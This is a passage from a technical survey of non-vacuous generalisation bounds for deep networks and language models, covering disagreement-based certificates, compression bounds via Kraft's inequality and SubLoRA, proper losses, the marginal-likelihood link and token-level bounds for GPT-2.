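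|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random subset, held-out bound | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Compressed network | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Network determined by a few selected examples | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Random predictor, PAC-Bayes bound | 4.8% | 28.1% |

These are by far the best certificates in this section for an unmodified network, but the best of them use a held-out bound for the surrogate, without PAC-Bayes. The PAC-Bayes surrogates started from networks pretrained on part of the data, and their KL divergences were below 5, so they are further examples where nearly all the learning happens when the prior is trained.

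The certificate for f is never lower than the certificate for h, even when f is the better network. On CIFAR-10, the PAC-Bayes surrogate h had a test error of 11.3% and a certificate of 14.0%. The target f had about half the surrogate's test error but twice its certificate, because every image that f got right and h got wrong counted as a disagreement.

The method makes sense only when labels are scarce, because otherwise f can be tested directly on labelled images. In these experiments, the images set aside had labels, and testing f on them would have given held-out bounds of about 0.7% and 6.6%, assuming the same error rates as on the test set.

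Bazinet and colleagues also let the surrogate train on f's predictions for the unlabelled examples, which adds a second complexity penalty. This gave certificates below 50% for two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, that classified product reviews as positive or negative. The disagreement bound also limits how much a model's error rate can rise when its weights are stored with fewer bits to make it faster, without needing a certificate for either version. For 4-bit versions of the two language models, the limit was about two percentage points.

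### Bounds from dividing up the inputs

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports certificates for 30 networks trained on ImageNet, which contains 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The largest has 645 million parameters. The method requires no noise, compression or surrogate, and it is not PAC-Bayes because it has no prior, posterior or KL divergence.

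The method divides the possible inputs into 200 cells, independently of the network and its training sample. The certificate is the training error plus a penalty that depends on the number of cells and on how evenly the training images fall into them. A large vision transformer with a training error of 3.5% and a test error of 20.3% gets a certificate of 30.0% with the best partition tried, which is based on the ImageNet validation images.

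The theorem behind these certificates is false for trained networks. The penalty doesn't depend on the network, and with the best partition it is always 26.5 percentage points. A model that has memorised the label of every training image and gives a wrong answer on every other image has a training error of 0, so its certificate would be 26.5%, but its risk is essentially 100%.

The proof goes wrong in a step that holds the trained model fixed and treats the training images in each cell as fresh, independent draws. On fresh images, the model's average loss would match its risk in that cell. But the model was trained on these images, so its average loss on them may differ from its risk, and a generalisation bound has to control that difference. The step would be correct for a model that was not trained on the images, but for such a model the ordinary held-out bound would need a penalty of only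 about 0.1 percentage points.

All 30 certificates lie above the measured test errors, but the theorem does not guarantee that this would hold for another network. Bazinet and colleagues treat the bound as valid but still found it nearly useless on smaller data sets. It was 87% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-10 is much harder.

Than and Phan also report that a quantity they call "alignment" has a correlation of 0.986 with test error across six networks. They computed alignment on the ImageNet validation set as a weighted sum of each network's error rates in the different cells, so a strong correlation with test error is expected.

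## Bounds from compressing the network

A prior over a list of models can give each one a positive weight, so the KL divergence stays finite even when the posterior puts all its weight on a single model. Any network stored on a computer is a finite string of bits, so it belongs to such a list. Compression bounds give most of the prior weight to networks with short descriptions. If training finds one that also fits the data, the guarantee covers that fixed network, without noise, margins or voting.

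### How a code defines a prior

A *code* assigns a string of bits to each model, and the number of bits is the model's *description length*. In a *prefix code*, no model's string is the beginning of another model's string. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix code for four models, and a reader who receives 110100 can only split it into 110, 10 and 0. *Kraft's inequality* states that the description lengths k(h) in any prefix code satisfy

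Σ 2^(−k(h)) ≤ 1.

We can see why by imagining an endless series of fair coin tosses, each written down as 0 or 1. The sequence begins with a given k-bit string with probability 2^(−k). It can't begin with the strings of two different models, because the shorter string would then be the beginning of the longer one. The probabilities of the models' strings therefore add up to at most 1.

So the numbers 2^(−k(h)) can serve as prior weights, and any weight left over can go to a dummy model that training never returns. In the example, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If the posterior puts all its weight on one model with a k-bit description, then

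KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(h)) = k ln 2 ≈ 0.693k.

For a list of models, the union bound is enough to prove the guarantee. Give each model a share P(h)δ of the permitted failure probability, and apply the bound for a model fixed in advance. The shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, for every model at once,

R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( (k(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

This is essentially McAllester's 1998 result for countable lists. The same argument gives a binary-kl version whose right-hand side is (k(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, without the ln(2√n) term of the general theorem.

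Ordinary computer files don't form a prefix code, because the computer records each file's length separately. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) handles this by giving each model with a k-bit description a weight of 2^(−k), multiplied by a probability for the length k. At most 2^k models can have k-bit descriptions, so the weights 2^(−k) add up to at most 1 for each length, and the products form a valid prior. If every length up to 2⁷² bits is equally likely, this adds 72 bits to the description length, or about 50 nats to the KL divergence.

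### The Solomonoff prior and real compressors

Different codes favour different models, so we might want one that works well for any kind of regularity. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(h) is the length of the shortest program that outputs h, in a fixed programming language whose programs form a prefix code. The *Solomonoff prior* gives h a weight proportional to 2^(−K(h)). These weights can be normalised because, by Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^(−K(h)) over all h is at most 1.

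No algorithm can compute K(h) for every h. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that outputs h requires knowing what every shorter program outputs, and there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever stop. But the bound only needs an upper limit on K(h). A compressed file together with the program that unpacks it is itself a program that outputs h, so its length is at least K(h). If a better compressor exists, the certificate is looser than necessary but still valid.

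If the designer fixes the unpacking program, the network's architecture and the random seed before training, only the compressed file adds to the description length. Otherwise, the designer could put all the trained weights into the unpacking program and report a file of one bit.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) turns this into a simple recipe in which one trains a network in any way, measures its training error and file size, and inserts both into the bound. The recipe is valid, but the bound is useful only if the file is very small.

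### How small the file has to be

Take n = 50,000 images in ten equally common classes, with δ = 0.05. A 100-kilobyte file has 800,000 bits, so its KL divergence is about 554,500, and the square-root penalty is

√( (554,500 + 3) / 100,000 ) ≈ 2.35.

This bound is vacuous whatever the training error. For a one-kilobyte file, the KL divergence is about 5,545 and the penalty is 0.24. The binary-kl version of the bound gives tighter certificates, shown here for a network with no training errors.

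| File size | Square-root certificate | Binary-kl certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kB | 235% | over 99.99% |
| 20 kB | 105% | 89% |
| 10 kB | 74% | 67% |
| 1 kB | 24% | 10.5% |
| 0.1 kB | 7.5% | 1.1% |

The limit of about 20 kB is the space needed to list the training labels. The labels of 50,000 images in ten classes take 50,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 166,000 bits, or 20.8 kB. If a network reproduces all the labels when given the images, its file is a description of the labels. Random labels almost never have a description much shorter than the plain list, as *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) shows by counting the available short programs. A network that has memorised random labels therefore needs about 20.8 kB or more. At that size, the KL divergence per image is ln 10, and the binary-kl certificate is 1 − exp(−ln 10)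 = 90%, the error rate of guessing. So a compression bound can't give a useful certificate to a network that has memorised random labels, whatever compression method is used.

### The first bound at ImageNet scale

Zhou and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They took a small version of MobileNet, an architecture designed to need little computation, and removed 67% of its weights (*pruning*). They then rounded each remaining weight to one of a few shared values (*quantisation*). This reduced the network from 5.93 MiB to 452 KiB.

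Adding Gaussian noise to the remaining weights reduced the effective size by a further 102 KiB, to 350 KiB, because a network that tolerates noise needs less precise weights. The prior is a mixture of Gaussians centred on the networks that the code can describe. With noise added, the certificate covers a random predictor instead of one fixed network.

The random predictor had a training error of 35%, and its certificate was 96.5%. When the predictor was allowed five guesses per image, the certificate was 89%. Random guessing has an error rate of 99.9% with one guess and 99.5% with five. The choice of bound mattered because the square-root form would have given about 123%. Zhou and colleagues used a version of Catoni's bound, which is much tighter when the KL divergence is larger than n.

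On MNIST, Zhou and colleagues certified an error of at most 46% for a network with an effective size of 6.23 KiB. The survey *Understanding the Generalization of Deep Neural Networks through PAC-Bayes bounds*, by Potapczynski, Lotfi and colleagues, fairly describes the MNIST and ImageNet bounds as non-vacuous but uninformative, since people expect much lower test errors. The pruned ImageNet network had a validation error of 40%. Zhou and colleagues calculated that, for a good bound, a network with 10% training error and 30% test error would have to fit into about 30 KiB. The bound on its error would then be about 32%.

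### Training in a random subspace

Lotfi and colleagues got much smaller files by limiting what training can change. If a network has D weights, they write its weight vector as

θ = θ₀ + A w,

where θ₀ is the random initialisation, A is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and w is a list of d numbers, with d much smaller than D. Training adjusts only w. Since the random seed determines θ₀ and A, the file only has to contain w. Harder tasks need more dimensions: the best certificates used d = 1,000 on MNIST, 3,500 on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs in 100 classes.

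They then quantise w, replacing each coordinate with the nearest of L shared values. A further stage of training adjusts these values and w together, so that the network adapts to the rounding. Finally, *arithmetic coding* uses fewer bits for common values than for rare ones. If a fraction p_j of the coordinates has the j-th value, the average is close to the entropy H = −Σ p_j log₂ p_j bits per coordinate. Including the list of shared values and their frequencies, the file needs at most

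⌈dH⌉ + L(16 + ⌈log₂ d⌉) + 2 bits.

With the MNIST settings, d = 1,000 and L = 7, the entropy is at most log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81, so the file is at most about 3,000 bits (a little under 0.4 kB). Choosing the best of 720 combinations of settings listed beforehand adds fewer than 10 bits.

The table below gives results for priors that use none of the images in the bound. In the last column, θ₀ comes from a network trained on a different data set, which is also valid. Lotfi and colleagues do not list the training errors, so the values here are approximate and come from solving the binary-kl bound for the training error that matches the published size and certificate.

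| Data | Description length | Training error | Certificate | Certificate with pretraining on other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 kB | 4% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| FashionMNIST (items of clothing) | 0.8 kB | 16% | 32.8% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 kB | 32% | 58.2% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 kB | 63% | 94.6% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet | 46 kB | 74% | 93.5% | – |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these certificates are well below 21.7% and 73.8%, the best in the earlier sections for data-free priors with noise on every weight. Most of the gain over earlier compression bounds comes from the subspace. When Lotfi and colleagues replaced it with pruning and kept the other steps, the CIFAR-10 description grew to 57.8 kB and the bound became vacuous. Later work combines the same idea with small trainable additions to language models.

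### The compressed network is not the one people use

The training errors in the table show how much accuracy the method gives up. On CIFAR-10, the certified network misclassifies about a third of its training images, while the ordinary network that Bazinet and colleagues trained on the same data had a test error of 5.8%. On ImageNet, Lotfi and colleagues lowered the certificate from 96.5% to 93.5%, but the certified network seems much less accurate than the earlier one, with a training error of about 74% instead of 35%.

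In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) make this their main criticism of the method. When they repeated it with training sets of different sizes, the quantised network's training error was large and rose towards its test error as the training set grew. They conclude that the bound is tight mainly because it starts from a large training error, and that it may reflect how well the compression scheme works more than why the original network generalises. The numbers in the table support this conclusion. A network with such a short description can hardly overfit, so its test error is probably close to its training error, and both errors are far higher than those of the network people would deploy.

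Zhang and Louis also object that the KL divergence stays almost flat as the training set grows, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This objection is less convincing because they appear to have kept the number of dimensions d fixed in each experiment, and with d and L fixed, the file length can't change much. Lotfi and colleagues choose d separately for each task, and their descriptions get longer on harder tasks.

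Tighter compression certificates exist, but most of the learning behind them happens before the compression. Bazinet and colleagues pretrained networks on 20% of the MNIST training set and 50% of the CIFAR-10 training set, then compressed only the later changes. The certificates were 2.5% and 20.2%, close to the test errors of 0.9% and 15.0%. But the descriptions of those changes took only about 300 bits, so the networks could have learned very little after pretraining. Lotfi and colleagues found the same with priors trained on part of the data. Their CIFAR-10 certificate fell to 16.6%, but the best number of dimensions was zero on every data set, so the network did not change at all after the prior. They accept that such a certificate is just a variant of a held-out bound, and therefore argue for data-free priors. Wilson, a co-author of that work, cites the 16.6% as evidence that bounds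 based on compressibility can be surprisingly tight, but the figure has almost nothing to do with compressibility.

Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge the gap between the original and compressed networks, and leave open whether one can bound the original network's error through the compressed one. Bazinet and colleagues have since done so with the disagreement method described in the previous section.

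### Cause or symptom

Even for the compressed network, a bound shows only that a short description and a low training error are sufficient for low risk, not that they are necessary. Networks may generalise for another reason, such as a good match between the architecture and the data, and that reason may also make them compressible.

In what they call a complementary result, Zhou and colleagues prove that if a training method overfits on average, the networks it produces must have high entropy, so no code can give them short descriptions on average. Saying that overfitting networks are hard to compress is logically the same as saying that easily compressed networks do not overfit, so it leaves open whether every network that generalises is compressible. They also trained 56-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with different fractions of random labels. Pruning half the weights caused almost no loss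 of training accuracy in any of the networks, even when every label was random. With heavier pruning, accuracy fell faster for the networks trained with more random labels.

Lotfi and colleagues state that they "make no claims about the reverse direction". They support compression as an explanation with experiments that change the data or the architecture. They compared a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in an image, with a fully connected one, each with about 500,000 weights. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the convolutional network was more compressible and had the better bound. After they shuffled the pixels, which destroys local patterns, the fully connected network had the better bound. With random labels, every bound was vacuous. In each case, compressibility changed in the same direction as generalisation. This is good evidence that description length captures something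 relevant, but shuffling the pixels changes many properties of the trained network at once, so the experiments can't isolate the cause.

It is harder to explain with these bounds why larger networks usually generalise better. Lotfi and colleagues varied the width of their convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and found the best bound when it had only slightly more weights than there were training images. As the network got wider than this, the description length grew slowly and the bound got worse. They call this a limitation and suggest that compression methods not restricted to linear subspaces might find shorter descriptions for larger networks.

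Wilson gives the stronger reply that larger networks tend more towards simple solutions, because flat regions take up more of the space of weights as the network grows. He says the 2022 bounds tighten with more parameters. One of the 2022 experiments does show this over a range of widths, with 20% of the labels corrupted and the number of dimensions fixed at 35,000. In the experiment on ordinary CIFAR-10, which chose the best number of dimensions for each width, the bounds loosen as the larger networks grow.

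## Losses for models that output probabilities

Nearly all the certificates so far bound an error rate, which depends only on the answer a model ranks first. Suppose that 60% of the students with an average grade of 60 pass. A curve that gives them a 0.51 chance of passing and a curve that gives them 0.99 both predict a pass, and both are wrong for the 40% who fail. A school that has to decide whom to tutor needs a loss that distinguishes the two curves.

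### Log loss and Brier loss

The log loss from the first section separates them, and so does the *Brier loss*, which is the squared difference (p − z)², where p is the forecast and z is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For this group, the averages are:

| Forecast | Error rate | Log loss | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 40% | 0.689 | 0.248 |
| 0.60 | 40% | 0.673 | 0.240 |
| 0.99 | 40% | 1.848 | 0.392 |

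If the true probability of an event is q, a forecast of p has an average log loss that exceeds its minimum by kl(q‖p) and an average Brier loss that exceeds its minimum by (p − q)². Losses like these, whose average is minimized only by forecasting the true probability, are called *strictly proper*.

Lamb and colleagues certify the Brier risk of language models used as safety judges. They write that risk as calibration − resolution + uncertainty. Suppose a model gives half the students a 0.9 chance of passing and the other half 0.3, and the pass rates in the two halves are 80% and 30%. The calibration term is the average squared gap between forecast and pass rate, 0.005. Resolution is the variance of the two pass rates, 0.0625, and it lowers the risk because the model has separated strong students from weak ones. Uncertainty is the variance of the outcome itself, 0.2475. The Brier risk is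 therefore 0.19.

The Brier loss never exceeds 1, so every earlier bound applies to it unchanged. The log loss has no upper limit, so those bounds fail for it without some further condition. For example, a curve might give top students zero chance of failing when one student in 10,000 is a top student who fails. About 98% of samples of 200 records contain no such student, and on those samples the curve's empirical risk looks excellent. But its true log loss is infinite, so any finite bound computed from those samples is false. In the proof, the exponential moment is infinite for this curve, so Markov's inequality gives no finite bound.

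### Keeping the loss bounded

One remedy is to use a different loss. If the loss lies between 0 and C, the linear form becomes

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λC²/8n,

as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) states it. With the best λ, the penalty is proportional to C. For more than two classes, the Brier loss adds up the squared differences over all classes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives this version as a score to maximise. As a loss it runs from 0 to 2, so C = 2.

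A bounded loss meets the condition by definition. But it changes little when the probability given to the actual outcome goes from small to very small. If that probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the two-class Brier loss rises from 0.980 to 0.9998, while the log loss doubles from 6.6 to 13.3 bits. This matters for language models, which often give the actual next token a low probability.

The *total variation distance* between two distributions, half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, is also at most 1. It is smallest when the forecast equals the true distribution, but the data contain only outcomes. The distance from the forecast to a single outcome y is 1 − p(y), which is not a proper loss. If a binary event has true probability 0.6 and the forecast gives it probability p, the average loss is 0.6 − 0.2p. This is lowest at p = 1, so the loss favors an overconfident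 forecast.

The other way to get a bounded loss is to keep the log loss and change the model. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, mix each prediction with a uniform distribution over the V possible tokens:

p_mixed(y|x) = (1 − α) p(y|x) + α/V.

Every token then has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss is at most log₂(V/α) bits. With V = 50,257 possible tokens and α = 0.01, the maximum loss is log₂(5,025,700) ≈ 22.3 bits. Uniform guessing has a loss of 15.6 bits, so a bound above 15.6 bits is vacuous. Mixing lowers a token's probability by at most 1%, which adds at most 0.0145 bits to the loss on that token.

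The cap enters the guarantee as a multiplier. For a model with prior weight P(h),

R(h) ≤ r(h) + Δ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ), with Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α).

Here Δ is the gap between the largest and smallest possible loss, also about 22.2 bits, so a square-root term of 0.1 adds 2.2 bits to the bound. More mixing lowers Δ but raises the training loss. Lotfi and colleagues choose α after training and count it as part of the model's description. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) avoids those extra bits by solving for the best value. If C now stands for the square-root term, mixing raises the training loss by at most about −ln(1 − α), and the loss range adds C ln(V/α). Their sum is smallest near α = C/(1 + C), which one can calculate from the description length and n. For C = 0.1, this gives an α of about 9%, and the total added to the bound falls from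 2.24 to 2.05 bits. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) adds a small output layer that sets α separately for each token, which tightens the bound noticeably.

Mixing caps the loss by construction, so it requires no assumption about how large the losses are on unseen data. However, the guarantee covers the mixed model, not the original one. With α = 0.01, about one in every hundred tokens sampled from the mixed model would be drawn uniformly at random.

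Bounding the log loss is worth the effort because the bound also limits many other losses, which helps when nobody knows yet which loss will matter. *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (2018) derives a PAC-Bayes bound of this kind. The Brier loss is a simple example. By Pinsker's inequality, (p − q)² is at most half of kl(q‖p), so a forecaster whose log loss is within 0.02 of the minimum has a Brier loss within 0.01 of the minimum Brier loss.

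### Assumptions about large losses

Instead of capping the loss, one can assume that large losses are rare. The strongest common assumption is that the loss is *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that its deviations from the mean are no more spread out than those of a bell curve with variance s². For every t,

E[exp(t(R(h) − loss))] ≤ exp(t²s²/2).

The old proof then works with λs²/2n in place of λC²/8n. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, also treat *sub-gamma* losses, which can have somewhat heavier tails and include the squared loss in linear regression.

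Weaker assumptions limit only the *moments*, the averages of powers of the loss. For a loss that is never negative, a limit m₂ on the average squared loss is enough. The inequality e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0 replaces Hoeffding's inequality, and the result in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) is

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λm₂/2n.

If higher moments are also finite, truncation gives faster rates. Alquier's doctoral thesis applies an ordinary bound to the loss capped at a threshold T, then adds the average amount by which the loss exceeds T. If the average p-th power of the loss is at most m_p, this excess is at most m_p/((p − 1)T^(p−1)). In *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024) choose T so that the penalty shrinks like n^(−(p−1)/p). This rate is 1/√n for p = 2 and approaches 1/n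 as p grows, though the training loss is then multiplied by a factor above 1. They also refine the method by setting losses above T to zero instead of to T, which removes a term T × Pr(loss > T) and improves the constants but not the rates.

No sample can confirm these assumptions. The 200 records without a failing top student are consistent with both a small m₂ and an infinite one. The limit must also hold for every model that the prior covers, or at least on average over the prior, not just for the model that training finds. Germain and colleagues give a formula for s² in linear regression, but it depends on the noise level and the length of the true weight vector, which the analyst doesn't know.

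A condition on each model separately is easier to verify. Lemire Paquin and colleagues assume that each model's loss has its own upper limit, even if no single limit covers all models, and apply Hoeffding's inequality model by model. If a network's inputs are bounded, its weights give such a limit. But Lotfi and colleagues point out that for the log loss this limit grows exponentially with the number of layers, so it is far too large for language models. They also see no recognisable tail behaviour in a language model's log loss. Mixing is therefore the practical choice for language models.

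### The link to the marginal likelihood

Under the log loss, PAC-Bayes theory and Bayesian statistics meet. The derivation by Germain and colleagues takes three steps. Measure the log loss in natural logarithms, and write L(h) for the *likelihood*, the probability that model h gives to all n observed labels together. The average log loss is r(h) = −ln L(h)/n, so

exp(−n r(h)) = L(h).

Now put λ = n into the Gibbs posterior, which minimises the linear form of the bound:

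Q(h) = P(h) L(h) / Z, where Z = E_P[L(h)].

This is Bayes' rule, and Z is the Bayesian evidence, also called the *marginal likelihood*. Finally, insert this posterior into the two terms that the bound trades off:

n r(Q) + KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[−ln L(h)] + E_Q[ln(L(h)/Z)] = −ln Z.

The likelihoods cancel, and the bound becomes

R(Q) ≤ −(ln Z)/n + ln(1/δ)/n + slack,

where the slack is C²/8 for a loss with range C and s²/2 for a sub-Gaussian loss.

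As a check, suppose 8 of 10 students pass, and two models have equal prior weight. The first gives every student a pass probability of 0.5, and the second gives 0.8. Their likelihoods are 0.00098 and 0.00671, so Z = 0.00384 and −ln Z = 5.56. The Bayesian posterior gives the second model a weight of 87%. The posterior's expected total training loss is 5.25 and its KL divergence from the prior is 0.31, which add up to −ln Z.

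Bayesian statisticians often choose the model class with the highest evidence. The identity shows that this choice also minimises the bound if the slack is the same for each class. Germain and colleagues fitted polynomials of degree 1 to 7 to 15 noisy points from a sine curve. The evidence was highest at degree 3. The KL divergence rose with every degree, while the training loss fell sharply from degree 2 to degree 3 and only slightly after that.

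The link to Bayesian inference is exact only for λ = n, and with that choice the slack does not shrink as n grows. For the capped language model, the loss has a range of 15.4 nats, so the slack is 15.4²/8 ≈ 30, almost three times the loss of uniform guessing (10.8). Germain and colleagues use a looser constant, which would make the slack about 119. In their regression example, the permanent gap is much smaller, at 0.14. Setting λ = √n makes the slack shrink to zero as n grows, but the best posterior then raises the likelihood to the power 1/√n, so it is no longer the Bayesian posterior.

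Other forms of the bound can also rank models differently from the evidence. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) notes that the complexity penalty is KL/n in the evidence but roughly √(KL/2n) in McAllester's bound. For example, one model class might have a training loss of 0.30 and KL/n = 0.001, and another a training loss of 0.28 and KL/n = 0.01. The evidence then favours the second (0.290 against 0.301), while McAllester's bound favours the first (0.322 against 0.351).

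### Averaged predictions and wrong model classes

So far R(Q) has been the average loss of single models drawn from Q. A Bayesian forecaster would instead average the models' probabilities and issue one forecast. Because −ln is a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives

−ln E_Q[p_h(y|x)] ≤ E_Q[−ln p_h(y|x)].

The three decision trees in the earlier example gave an averaged forecast of a 0.71 chance of passing. If the student passes, this forecast has a log loss of 0.34, while the trees have an average loss of 0.39. If the student fails, the losses are 1.24 and 1.53. The averaged forecast has the lower loss in both cases, so a bound on R(Q) covers it too, without the factor of two that a majority vote requires. The averaged forecast also involves no random draw.

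But the gap in Jensen's inequality can be large, and then a learner that minimises R(Q) may not minimise the loss of its averaged forecast. In the group where 60% pass, if the only available models have pass probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the class is *misspecified*, meaning that neither model is right. Their average log losses are 0.984 and 1.424. After 200 students with 120 passes, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on the first model by 9⁴⁰, so the Bayesian forecast is 0.9, with a loss of 0.984. A posterior with 62.5% of its weight on the first model would forecast exactly 0.6 and reach the minimum loss of 0.673. Bayes' rule does not produce this posterior because the average loss of its individual models is higher, at 1.149.

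More data would only make the Bayesian posterior more certain of the better single model. *Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2019) proves the general result that minimising the average loss of single models gives the best averaged forecast only if no mixture beats the best single model. This condition holds when the model class contains the true distribution, but seldom otherwise.

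Masegosa's remedy is a sharper form of Jensen's inequality that credits disagreement among the models:

loss of the averaged forecast ≤ R(Q) − V(Q),

where V(Q) is the average, over outcomes, of the variance of p_h(y|x) under Q divided by 2 max_h p_h(y|x)². The learner minimises an empirical version of the right-hand side plus a KL term. The credit can be too small to matter. In the two-model example it is at most 0.099, and the minimum of R(Q) − V(Q) still puts all the weight on the first model. If 55% of the students passed instead of 60%, the minimum would be at a weight of 78%, and the loss would fall from 1.09 to 0.76, where the best possible value is 0.69.

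Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2020), in *PAC^m-Bayes*, get closer to the real target by averaging the probabilities of m models drawn from Q before taking the logarithm. They minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ E[ −ln( (1/m) Σⱼ p_hⱼ(yᵢ|xᵢ) ) ] + KL(Q‖P)/(βn),

where β sets the weight of the data against the prior. With m = 1 and β = 1, this gives the Bayesian posterior, and as m grows the first term approaches the training loss of the averaged forecast. In the original two-model example, m = 2 is already enough. Leaving aside the small KL term, the best weight on the first model is 72%, the forecast is 0.67 and the loss is 0.684.

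Their own illustration fits a bell curve of fixed width to five observations from a distribution with two humps, each twice as wide as the model's curve. The KL divergence from the truth to the forecast was 9.6 bits for the Bayesian posterior, or 10.0 bits with unlimited data, and 0.38 bits for their method. Minimising the training loss of the averaged forecast without a KL term gave 0.5 bits, so most of the gain in this example comes from changing the loss.

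Neither training method produces a certificate by itself. Each bound contains an exponential moment that doesn't depend on Q, so it can be left out of the training objective, but its value depends on the unknown distribution of the data. If the loss is capped, one can bound that moment by treating each group of m models as a single model. The group's KL divergence is m × KL(Q‖P), so increasing m brings the target closer to the averaged forecast but also increases the penalty.

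### Several kinds of error at once

An average loss also does not show which mistakes a model makes. A doctor may consider a missed cancer three times as bad as a false alarm and later revise that ratio. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound on Confusion Matrix for Multi-Class Classification* (2012) bounds the difference between the empirical and true confusion matrices, which tabulate actual classes against predicted ones. But it measures that difference by a spectral norm, which only loosely limits the error in any single entry.

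Adams, Shawe-Taylor and Guedj, in *Controlling Multiple Errors Simultaneously with a PAC-Bayes Bound*, divide the possible results into M types, such as correct, false alarm and miss. Let **r**(Q) be the list of their frequencies on the sample and **R**(Q) the list of their true probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

kl(**r**(Q)‖**R**(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(ξ(n, M)/δ))/n,

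where kl is now the divergence between two distributions over M results. The proof follows Maurer's, with counts of M results in place of counts of errors. The function ξ depends only on n and M. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the logarithmic term is 12.2 for three types and 39 for ten, compared with 8.3 in the ordinary binary-kl bound.

To bound the total loss for any set of weights on the error types, one finds the list **R** that satisfies the inequality and gives the largest weighted total. The guarantee covers all weights at once, so the doctor can change their ratio without retraining the model or recomputing the bound on the divergence. The theorem also applies to models that output probabilities, if one counts errors as though the model drew its answer at random from its forecast. For the plain error rate, this gives the same 1 − p(y) loss as before, which rewards overconfidence.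 In regression, the types can be ranges of the loss, so the theorem gives information about how often large losses occur as well as the average loss.

The experiments used a two-class version of MNIST and HAM10000, a set of skin lesion photographs, with losses of 1 and 3 for the two kinds of error. With a prior learned from part of the data, the average loss was at most 0.264 on MNIST and 0.838 on HAM10000, with probability 94%.

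Computing a separate binary-kl bound for each error type, with δ divided among them, is simpler and also covers every weighting of the types. Adams and colleagues compared the two methods by the share of all possible lists **R** that each does not rule out. On MNIST, this share was 0.25% for the joint theorem and 0.28% for the separate bounds. On HAM10000, it was 0.12% and 0.11%. With three types, the joint theorem is therefore about as tight as the separate bounds. Its practical advantage is that Adams and colleagues also derive the gradient of the worst-case weighted loss, so a network can be trained on that loss directly.

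## Language models, from next-token prediction to safety judges

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. In fine-tuning, developers adapt it to a narrower task, such as solving mathematics problems or deciding whether another model's output is safe. Researchers have computed certificates for both stages, nearly all with priors based on description length. The certificates bound quite different quantities in the two stages.

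### Whole documents as examples

Lotfi and colleagues computed the first non-vacuous bounds for language models in 2023. They trained versions of GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about 9 billion tokens. Tokens within a document depend on each other, so the team treated each document as one independent example. The loss on a document is the average log loss per token, capped by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution. The risk is the expected loss on a new document from the same source.

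This is a natural quantity to bound, but it makes the sample small compared with the model. The results were similar with the text cut into about 8.8 million chunks of 1,024 tokens. To keep the square-root term of the bound at 0.1, which adds about 2.2 bits per token, the model's description can be at most 254,000 bits long, or one bit for every 490 weights.

They therefore needed very heavy compression. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix and adds to it the product of two thin trainable matrices. For a 768 × 768 matrix, a rank-4 product has 6,144 trainable numbers instead of 589,824. *SubLoRA* compresses further by training those numbers only within a random subspace, as in the earlier experiments on images.

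For chunks of text, the SubLoRA model had a bound of 12.09 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. The bound was 12.90 bits for LoRA alone and 65.37 for the uncompressed model. The bound on the error rate of the model's top-ranked token was 96.2%. The certified model also generated ungrammatical text, so the guarantee applied to a model of little practical use.

### Tokens as examples

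*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* treats each of the 9 billion tokens as an example. For the same square-root term of 0.1, the description can then be 260 million bits long, or about two bits per weight of GPT-2.

Tokens are not independent, so the proof has to replace the step that used independence. Let ℓᵢ be the log loss of a fixed model h on token i, and let x₍<ᵢ₎ be the text before it (the *context*). Define

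Zᵢ = E[ℓᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎] − ℓᵢ,

the expected loss on the next token given this context, minus the loss on the token that actually came next. Whatever the context, Zᵢ is zero on average. A sequence with this property is a *martingale difference sequence*.

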